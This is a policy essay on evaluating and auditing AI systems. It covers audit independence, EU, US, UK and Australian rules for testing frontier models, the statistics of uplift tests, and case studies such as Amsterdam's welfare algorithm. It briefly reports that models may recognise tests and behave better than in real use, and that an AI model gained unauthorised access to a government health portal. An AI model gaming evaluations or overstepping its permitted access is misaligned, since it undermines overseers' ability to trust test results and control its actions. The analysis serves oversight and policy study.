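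A legal right of access would address a different weakness, the lack of information about the system being audited. Barcelona Activa could not learn how TalentClue ranked people. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside developer for data about its own software and failed to give state auditors complete and timely answers. Kalkar and colleagues propose that auditors list the information they need before they begin, and that an arbitrator settle disputes. If information is still missing, "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding it.

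Vendors object that auditors could leak trade secrets or expose a system to attackers. Large companies can reduce much of this risk with confidentiality agreements and secure rooms where auditors can inspect data but not copy it. For a vendor with ten employees, the cost of an audit may be a bigger problem than these risks. Besides the vendor's files, auditors need the deployer's records of who was shortlisted, which the deployer may not have kept.

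Even when auditors are accredited and have access, the company being audited still hires them. To change this, Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund into which companies would have to pay fees. An administrator would choose a qualified verification organisation and pay it for completed work, whatever it found. A company could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest but could not pick the replacement, so it would gain nothing by shopping for a favourable result.

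This remedy is the only one that meets the strict definition of independence, and also the hardest to set up. It needs a designation body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator and institutions to validate the methods, most of which do not exist. The precedents support only parts of it. American companies pay fees for a board that oversees financial auditors, but still choose their own auditor. Drug companies pay fees towards the regulator's review of their medicines and cannot choose another regulator, yet critics argue that the money has made the regulator too eager to approve. The same could happen with a fund for AI audits, and its administrator would be an obvious target for lobbying. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they have an interest in the market they describe.

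Britain has chosen to move more slowly. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for "trusted third-party AI assurance", its term for outside checks on AI. The department thought it too early to formally accredit audit firms while standards were still immature. It planned instead to convene experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and work out what information companies should give auditors. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

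The British plan avoids certifying methods that nobody has validated, and the government can still make parts of it compulsory later. Until then, a vendor can hire an auditor who has not signed the code, withhold the training data, and publish the result as an independent audit.

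## Testing general-purpose models before release

An auditor who examines the hiring tool knows what it is for and can collect suitable CVs to test it on. Testing for fitness for purpose is of little help to the company that trained the language model inside the tool, because the model has hundreds of purposes. The company's customers use it to rank applicants, translate contracts, write software and search other people's software for flaws, and some will find uses that the company never considered.

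Firms that build on a general-purpose model can test it for their own purposes, but if lawmakers leave evaluation to them, they may miss dangers that come from the model itself. If a model can talk a beginner through making a nerve agent, a hiring tool built on it may have that ability too, and a supermarket using the tool to hire staff would not think to check for it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that every system built on a model inherits its capabilities, and that examining one application cannot reveal them all.

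The newest rules regulate models by their capability instead of their intended purpose. Whether the strictest duties apply depends largely on how much computing went into a model, and testers look for a short list of severe harms.

### Compute thresholds and lists of harms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which is presumed when its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Engineers estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text.

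| Invented model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the line in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | Neither |
| B | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | The EU |
| C | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | The EU, California and New York |

A company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and an authority can tell whether the model required testing without testing it first. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. If engineers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations now will take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, and new models with that ability will fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one and get much of the ability with a fraction of the compute. EU law partly addresses these problems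 by allowing the European Commission to apply the same requirements to a model below the threshold. A provider above the threshold can also argue that its model lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to indicate.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models names four risks that every signatory must assess in its most capable models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. California's law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

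These lists change what counts as a good result. El Filali and Bedar adopt a definition under which evaluation provides "early warning when a model is approaching a capability threshold". A recruiter wants a model to score high at ranking CVs, but a tester who asks a model to design a virus hopes for a low score. A developer therefore has little reason to try hard to get the model's best performance during the test.

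The lists also exclude most ordinary harms. If a model ranks female job applicants too low, for example, the harm does not meet a threshold of 50 deaths in one incident, so the firm that makes the hiring tool and the employers who use it remain responsible for finding the fault.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not set a pass mark or specify who does the testing, and El Filali and Bedar note that the methods are still disputed.

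The Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. A company that signs its safety chapter goes through roughly these steps for each model:

1. It identifies the systemic risks, which include the four on the list and any others that its own analysis turns up.
2. It runs tests, gathers other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the results with "risk tiers" that it has defined in advance, mostly in terms of capabilities, and leaves a margin for error.
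4. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.
5. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for going ahead.

A tier for cyberattacks might read "can break into a well-defended company network without human help". A company that wrote this down before testing would find it awkward to decide afterwards that the ability was harmless. However, each company writes its own tiers, so two companies could test equally capable models and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

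The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market, though the full version may follow up to 15 working days later if the company files an interim one. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. Since the company normally picks and pays these evaluators, their work counts as a commissioned check by the standard used for audits above.

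Every provider of such a model must comply with Article 55, but the Code applies only to those that sign it, and Meta refused to in 2025. Schwab and colleagues note that following the Code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, and no such standard for general-purpose models exists yet. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to make a code valid for everyone. A company that has not signed the Code therefore has to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies with Article 55. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine its provider.

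Neither the article nor the Code obliges a provider to show that its model will benefit anyone.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones. The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, tests for catastrophic risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them.

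SB 53 does not require developers to use outside evaluators. They only have to disclose whether they did, which might embarrass those that used none into hiring some. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The law also requires developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which the European rules mostly don't cover.

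New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended text instead follows California's approach of requiring published frameworks and reports. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, and created an oversight office within its financial regulator. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

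In both states the developer tests its own model against its own thresholds, and neither law requires it to assess the model's benefits. The duty is legally binding, but the company decides most of what it involves. The duty may still be useful, because a developer that releases a model above its published threshold breaks the law, rather than only a voluntary commitment.

### Voluntary testing by governments

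The US federal government has set up its own tests, which are voluntary for developers and measure only whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the resulting framework on time.

The tests and their threshold are classified, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the procedure. National security officials design benchmarks for advanced hacking, and a model that exceeds the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks a participating developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

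These tests are more independent than most, because the developer neither chooses the tester nor pays for the work. But the Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, since they do not depend on AI companies for money and already have secure facilities. Adding an assessor would take time, which is already short at 30 days, but it would allow outside review without publishing the benchmark, which attackers could learn from and developers could train their models to pass.

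No one weighs benefits in these tests, but the trusted-partner scheme is based on a potential benefit. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful for repairing them as for exploiting them, so a power company that gets it first can fix its own network before attackers have the same model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a wider range of abilities. According to Schwab and colleagues, it examines what models can do, how well their safeguards hold and how much they help people with dangerous tasks. But it has no statutory mandate and sees only the models companies choose to submit. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which summarises a Telegraph story, reports that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with AISI, but reversed that request in October.

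Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants firmer arrangements. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, of independent verification of companies' safety claims, and of safety evidence before release.

Ministers have declined to close these gaps by law. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), a Press Association report, quotes Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing because companies develop these models mainly in the United States and China, and Britain could lose access to them if it passed such a law.

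There is some evidence for this worry. Apple and Meta delayed AI features in the EU in 2024 and blamed its rules. But those rules concerned competition and privacy, and the features arrived within about a year. A British law could also require only the report that a company already writes for the AI Office, which would add little to its costs. Without such a law, Britain may not get the report. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that companies can easily prepare fuller paperwork for some countries than for others, because the model, which is the expensive part, is the same everywhere. British users would then benefit from any fixes that the European tests prompted, but British officials might never see the test results.

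### Australia's plan and the Paris Call

Australia has decided to legislate. In July 2026 the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* promised national standards that would "capture the opportunity, share the benefits and keep Australians safe". On 10 November, after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a government health data portal, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced duties that concern only safety. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that frontier companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and quickly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that companies will have to assess risks and keep disclosing their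 safety frameworks.

A duty to "allow" evaluation is weaker than a ban on releasing a model before it has been evaluated. Xinhua mentions no such ban, so the plan may not be a pre-deployment evaluation requirement. Much will depend on whether the bill gives evaluators access before release, and for how long. The country's AI Safety Institute could do the work, since it has begun testing frontier systems, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

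The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is broader but much vaguer. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", a phrase that also weakens the Council of Europe's convention. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

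| Scheme | Who tests | Does it bind? | When | Are benefits weighed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and Code | The provider, usually with outside evaluators under the Code | The article does; the Code binds signatories | Report due by market release | Not required |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Yes | Report before or at release | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | From January 2027 | As in California | Not required |
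| US, Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | No | Up to 30 days before first release to partners | Not in the test |
| Britain | AISI | No | Before release, if the company agrees | Not in the test |
| Australia | Independent evaluators | If parliament passes the law | Not announced | Not among the announced duties |
| Paris Call | Outsiders, "where appropriate" | No | No deadline | No common test of risks or benefits |

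Leaving benefits out of the evaluation is easier to defend for general-purpose models than for the council's fraud tool. Nobody can add up the benefits of a model with hundreds of purposes, and few benefits would justify helping someone make a nerve agent. But the ability to hack also has good uses, and a rule that considers only danger could keep a model from people who defend computer systems while attackers use a rival model.

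### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Rules that bind the developer of a model are rarer than one might expect from the number of AI policies. Schwab and colleagues looked for them in 20 jurisdictions that make rules for AI but have no frontier developer, including Australia, Brazil, Britain, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the EU. Five researchers searched statutes, guidance, strategies and bills between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They read the original texts rather than summaries, and used the same search terms and eight-step relevance test for every jurisdiction. If they found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

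They found 101 relevant documents, which contained 136 provisions on evaluating models or checking claims about them.

| Feature | Provisions out of 136 |
|---|---|
| In binding law | 6 |
| Name self-assessment | 90 |
| Admit an independent third party | 30 |
| Put the duty on a deployer | 43 |
| Put the duty on a provider | 40 |
| Put the duty on a national authority | 30 |
| Set up institutions or tools without requiring any test | 23 |

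The categories overlap because some provisions let a company choose between assessing itself and hiring an outside assessor. Two-thirds of the provisions name self-assessment, and fewer than one in twenty are in binding law.

Only four of the six binding provisions require anyone to carry out an evaluation. Two of these, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, bind the companies that build models, according to the paper's section on evaluation. Of the other two, one concerns the AI Office's own checks on certain systems built on general-purpose models, and the other requires audits of impact assessments for AI in Brazilian courts.

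The paper's abstract contradicts this, stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The Korean statute supports the abstract's claim. Article 30 is mainly about government support for voluntary verification and certification. It tells businesses that offer high-impact AI to make efforts to obtain these in advance. The Act's duty on fundamental rights uses the same weak wording. "High-impact" also refers to the area of use, such as medicine or hiring, not to a model's capabilities.

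Article 32 sets out South Korea's stricter duty, which covers systems trained with very large amounts of computing. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The businesses responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the government. This duty is legally binding, but it concerns risk assessment, which Schwab and colleagues count separately from evaluation, and a company could conceivably fulfil much of it through paperwork alone.

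Most of the 136 provisions name a kind of test without giving a benchmark, a pass mark or a definition of failure. Safety testing is the most common kind, named in 21 provisions. Only four provisions, three of them from the Australian state of New South Wales, call for testing whether people can stop or override a system. Two call for "human uplift" tests, which measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

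The study covers only texts, not behaviour. This matters in Japan, where every relevant document is formally non-binding but companies treat ministry guidance as mandatory, according to a Japanese expert who spoke to the researchers. Japan's guidance may therefore lead to more testing than a neglected statute would in another country. The number of provisions is also a poor measure of their strength. New South Wales alone supplies 13 of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions, while Article 55 counts as only one. The researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes it less surprising that the EU covers them best. The paper is a working draft and contains another mistake besides the Korean one, since the text lists no evaluation provisions for Taiwan, but the main table lists some.

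None of this undermines the central finding, because six binding provisions are few however they are counted. Few more are on the way. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills that would make evaluation compulsory, but none has passed, and two experts expected Chile's to go no further in its present form. Governments have been quicker to create testing institutes. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

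### What an adequate test would require

The Universal Guidelines call for an "adequate" evaluation, and human uplift tests show how much room for interpretation that word leaves. Suppose a developer recruits 200 people without scientific training and gives them a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a biological weapon. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Twenty people succeed in the first group and 26 in the second.

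The model seems to have raised the success rate by 6 percentage points, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 6-point decrease to an 18-point increase. The developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift", and a cautious regulator could reply that the test had not ruled out an uplift of 18 points. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to between 2 and 10 points, but few developers will recruit 2,000 volunteers for every new model.

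An adequate pass mark therefore has to specify how large an effect is unacceptable and whether an inconclusive result permits release. "Release if we can rule out an uplift of more than 5 points" would block the model in both versions of the experiment, while "release unless we find a significant uplift" would pass it in the first. The second rule also gives developers a reason to run small tests, which rarely find anything significant.

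The time evaluators get matters as much as sample size. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. In a week, an outside evaluator can run standard tests but is unlikely to discover a new way around a model's safeguards. If the evaluator finds nothing, the company can still announce that outsiders tested the model. Access varies between evaluators as well as between models. American officials can ask for 30 days with a model that is good at hacking, but a university group without government backing gets only the access the company offers.

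Even a long and careful test may poorly predict how a model will perform in real use. El Filali and Bedar describe benchmarks with tasks that no one has in real life, such as responding to a patient's sore elbow by choosing from a list of answers. They prefer tests such as SWE-bench, which uses real faults from public software projects. They also argue that one correct answer proves very little about an agent, because an agent takes many steps and may succeed once but later fail under slightly different conditions.

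Tests before release can also miss failures that show up only at the scale of public use. If one dangerous request in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a test with 5,000 such requests has only a 5% chance of detecting the weakness. If people send 10 million such requests after release, about 100 will succeed. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as OpenAI's system card (a safety report published with a model) for GPT-6.2 Astra indicated in November 2026. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, its results would make it look safer than it is.

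Testing models before release is worth requiring, though it is better at revealing dangerous capabilities than at ruling them out. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, however artificial the test. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or stopped too early. A sensible law would treat the discovery of a dangerous capability as a reason to act, and a failure to find one as weak evidence of safety, to be combined with safeguards and with monitoring after release.

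Defenders of vague laws reply that precise pass marks would soon be out of date, which is true of fixed benchmarks. El Filali and Bedar note that models now master tests in months that would once have lasted for years, so a score written into a statute in 2024 would be meaningless today. But instead of choosing the score themselves, legislators can require each developer to publish its pass mark before testing begins, explain how it treats uncertainty, and give a qualified outsider enough time to repeat the test. California already requires developers to publish how they set thresholds, and the Code of Practice requires signatories to define tiers in advance.

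The same requirement should specify what the developer tests. A company that runs its model on its own servers can reasonably test it with its filters on, if it also tests whether people can get around them. That is not enough for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and alter its parameters, and users can remove its safeguards within days. Before release, its developer has to find out what the model can do without those safeguards, because it cannot recall the copies afterward.

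## What happens when the evaluation is unfavourable

A rule that requires an organisation to evaluate an AI system often leaves the organisation to decide what to do if the result is unfavourable. For example, a developer might find a dangerous ability in its model before release, or a council might find that its fraud-screening tool wrongly stops payments to one in five honest claimants with two jobs.

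### Four consequences

A bad result can have four consequences. Under refusal, the council cannot use the tool. Under correction, it can use the tool once it has fixed the fault. Under acceptance, a named official can take responsibility for the risk and launch the tool unchanged. Under a record rule, the council only has to record or publish the result.

| Instrument | Usual consequence of a bad result | Who could refuse |
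|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidelines, with memorandum | Refusal, if the risks are substantial | The institution itself |
| GDPR, Articles 35 and 36 | Correction | The data protection authority |
| EU AI Act, high-risk requirements | Correction | The provider, or a notified body where the law requires one |
| M-25-21 | Acceptance | The agency |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Acceptance | The company |
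| Canada's directive | Record, with more safeguards at higher impact levels | At the highest levels, the senior official or ministers who must approve the system |
| California's SB 53 | Record | The developer, under thresholds it wrote itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Record | Nobody before use begins |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Record | Nobody, under this law |

The strictest rule in the table, from The Public Voice, has no legal force.

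The GDPR comes closest to letting an outside body block a deployment. If an organisation's data protection assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has up to eight weeks to reply, or 14 if the case is complex, and can forbid the processing. But the organisation itself judges whether the remaining risk is high, so it can avoid the consultation by concluding that its safeguards are good enough.

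M-25-21 requires agencies to stop any high-impact use of AI that does not follow the minimum practices. These practices are mostly steps to carry out, such as testing, rather than results to achieve. An agency that has completed them all and found serious problems may usually continue if an official accepts the risk.

### Is it still a condition if nobody can fail?

An AI evaluation that cannot end in refusal may seem to be no condition on deployment at all, like a driving test that every learner must take but can fail and still be allowed to drive.

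A law can require that somebody evaluate a system, that the result be good enough, or both. Most of the instruments in the table impose only the duty to evaluate. This is still a legal duty, and a council that launches its tool without an impact assessment breaks Article 27. Its value depends on whether people who study a problem then act differently, and there are more than fifty years of experience with this under US environmental law.

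### The ski resort at Sandy Butte

In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 statute behind most later impact assessments, required the US Forest Service to study the effects before deciding. Its study of almost 150 pages compared five options, from no resort to one with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. The agency predicted that 31 of the 75 animal species it considered would decline within ten years, and that wood smoke from new buildings nearby would pollute the valley's air. It gave only outlines of most of the remedies it proposed, and many of them depended on the county government.

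The Forest Service decided to issue a permit anyway, and four organisations sued. An appeals court held that the agency first had to work out how to reduce the harm. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned that judgment in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The justices held that the Act requires an agency to take a hard look at the effects and discuss possible remedies, but not to adopt them. In the court's words, the Act forbids "uninformed" rather than "unwise" decisions, so the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the valley's entire herd of mule deer.

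The justices also defended this arrangement, because they thought the procedure was "almost certain" to affect what an agency decides, since officials discover problems before they have committed money. Publication also helps critics and other authorities. The final study included objections from the state's game department and from Friends of the Earth, and it warned the county about the smoke early enough for it to restrict wood stoves. Nobody built the resort, but this is poor evidence that studies influence outcomes, because the project stalled for financial and logistical reasons and ended in 1995, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history.

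The defence is weaker for AI because most AI rules lack the features it depends on. The Forest Service had to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them. Opponents could also ask a court to block a permit that rested on an inadequate study. US agencies do not have to publish their AI impact assessments, and the Office of Management and Budget says that its memorandum M-25-21 creates no rights for the public. A woman who loses her disability pension therefore cannot rely on the memorandum to sue an agency that skipped its assessment.

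Environmental studies also work alongside laws that prohibit some actions. The Supreme Court mentioned the Endangered Species Act, under which federal agencies must ensure that their actions are unlikely to jeopardise a threatened species. If a study reveals such a danger, opponents can use it to challenge the action under that Act. Similarly, an evaluation that finds bias in a hiring tool can be used under discrimination law, but often no equivalent law covers a tool that treats everyone equally badly.

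Even in environmental law, opponents of a project now have less power. In 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the content of environmental studies, and held that a flawed study does not automatically invalidate a project's approval. A duty to study is still valuable where outsiders can read and use the result, but an assessment that stays in an agency's files comes much closer to having no consequences, whatever it finds.

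### Amsterdam's welfare model

Officials sometimes reject a system even when no law requires them to, as happened in Amsterdam. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, yet they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together, and their main article is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

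The city did almost everything that advocates of evaluation recommend. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of data protection, human rights and the use of AI. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates, did not. The council persuaded the city to remove some variables but still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

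The city then tested the model for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
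| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Three of these measures showed bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last showed bias against Dutch ones. If problems really are more common in one group's applications, correcting one measure tends to make another worse, so the city had to choose. It chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city's caseworkers were instead biased against women and Dutch citizens, whom they wrongly flagged more often.

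To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in its training. For example, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation, and more to Western ones. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. However, it had already been more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly, and this got worse after the correction. The city missed this because it had not tested for it.

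Smart Check would probably have passed if the law had required only a satisfactory test on old applications, but the city also ran a pilot in 2023 with nearly 1,600 new ones. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned, in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

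Lighthouse Reports offers a partial explanation. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. Because the model was trained on an unusually suspicious group, its threshold for flagging people was probably too low. The city could easily have raised it, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the rest. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a caseworker also reviewed each application during the pilot. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, in which case the city could compare the model's results only with earlier figures.

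In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000 on the model, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

Groot Wassink told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. That political pressure had much the same effect as a legal bar. The team had also decided in advance to judge the pilot on bias and performance, which made it hard to redefine success afterwards. Smart Check's entry in the public Algorithm Register was last changed in September 2025. It lists the system as out of use but still includes the city's claims,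 made before the pilot, that the model is fairer and more effective than its staff.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that when the city rejected the model, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased. The city has promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. The caseworkers' bias is a good reason to evaluate them as carefully as the model, but not a good reason to keep a model that had done no better.

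### The American deadline

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply M-25-21's minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. These were some of the results:

| Agency | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; returned four uses to the pre-deployment stage or retired them |
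| Labor | Reported that it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the standards |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, though the independent review was incomplete |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; had not met all the requirements for its remaining deployed use |
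| Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security | Published no updated inventory |

A few systems went out of use because of the deadline. But these results show whether agencies followed procedures, not whether their systems performed well. For instance, Veterans Affairs uses AI to help review colonoscopies, and a completed form shows that the department reported its safeguards but doesn't show how many growths the software misses. FedScoop does not report that any agency stopped using a system because of a bad test result.

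It also does not mention any penalty for the departments that published nothing. One of them, Homeland Security, has an app called Mobile Fortify that agents use to photograph people and identify them by searching a database. The department had been through a partial government shutdown of more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, did not accept this as an excuse, since agencies had known the deadline for a year. Just Security notes that the 2024 memorandum had already required agencies to stop using AI that they could not bring into compliance.

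Homeland Security later published an update, in which FedScoop found that the department had moved a few uses from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". The department gave no justification for moving one of them, a mobile identity service for travellers. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in October that the department and its immigration enforcement agency had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

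Other agencies may also have avoided the problem by classifying few or none of their AI uses as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that Health and Human Services put just two of its nearly 450 uses in that category and demoted several others. The Small Business Administration had identified none. In September 2026, its inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

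### Waivers and reclassification

An agency that wants to avoid a requirement can seek a waiver or decide that its system is not high-impact. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made waivers fairly difficult to get. Only the agency's chief AI officer can grant one, after finding in writing that the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

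An official can reclassify a system that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact just by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. The budget office sees the reasons if it asks for them, and the decision doesn't have to be renewed each year. Agencies must publish a summary of both waivers and reclassifications, with a justification, but they don't always do so, as Homeland Security's traveller service shows.

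Unsurprisingly, then, FedScoop found several reclassifications and hardly any waivers. The waiver it describes excuses a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The Energy Department does not consider the tool high-impact, so the tool apparently did not need a waiver.

Some reclassifications are sensible, since an assistant that drafts emails at a laboratory hardly needs the same assessment as an app that identifies people by their faces. The difficult cases depend on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision, because most agencies can point to a person who makes the final choice.

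Hiring is one such case. M-25-21 presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact if it meets that definition. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI that helps to evaluate applicants usually does not meet it. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports the office's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool could summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly influence who gets a job, without any of the required safeguards.

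The personnel office's argument works only for applicants whom the official actually reviews. Suppose 500 people apply and the software recommends 20. An official might read those 20 applications carefully and never open the other 480. For those 480 people, the software's output is practically the only basis for the decision.

Careful review also takes time, which some agencies no longer have. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, attributes the word "untenable" to an IT official at the Agriculture Department. This is one official's view and is not specifically about hiring, but it suggests that agencies should have to show that the review takes place before relying on it for an exemption.

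### The EU provider's own exemption

The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though Annex III lists its area of use. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished or only prepares material for an assessment. A program that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify.

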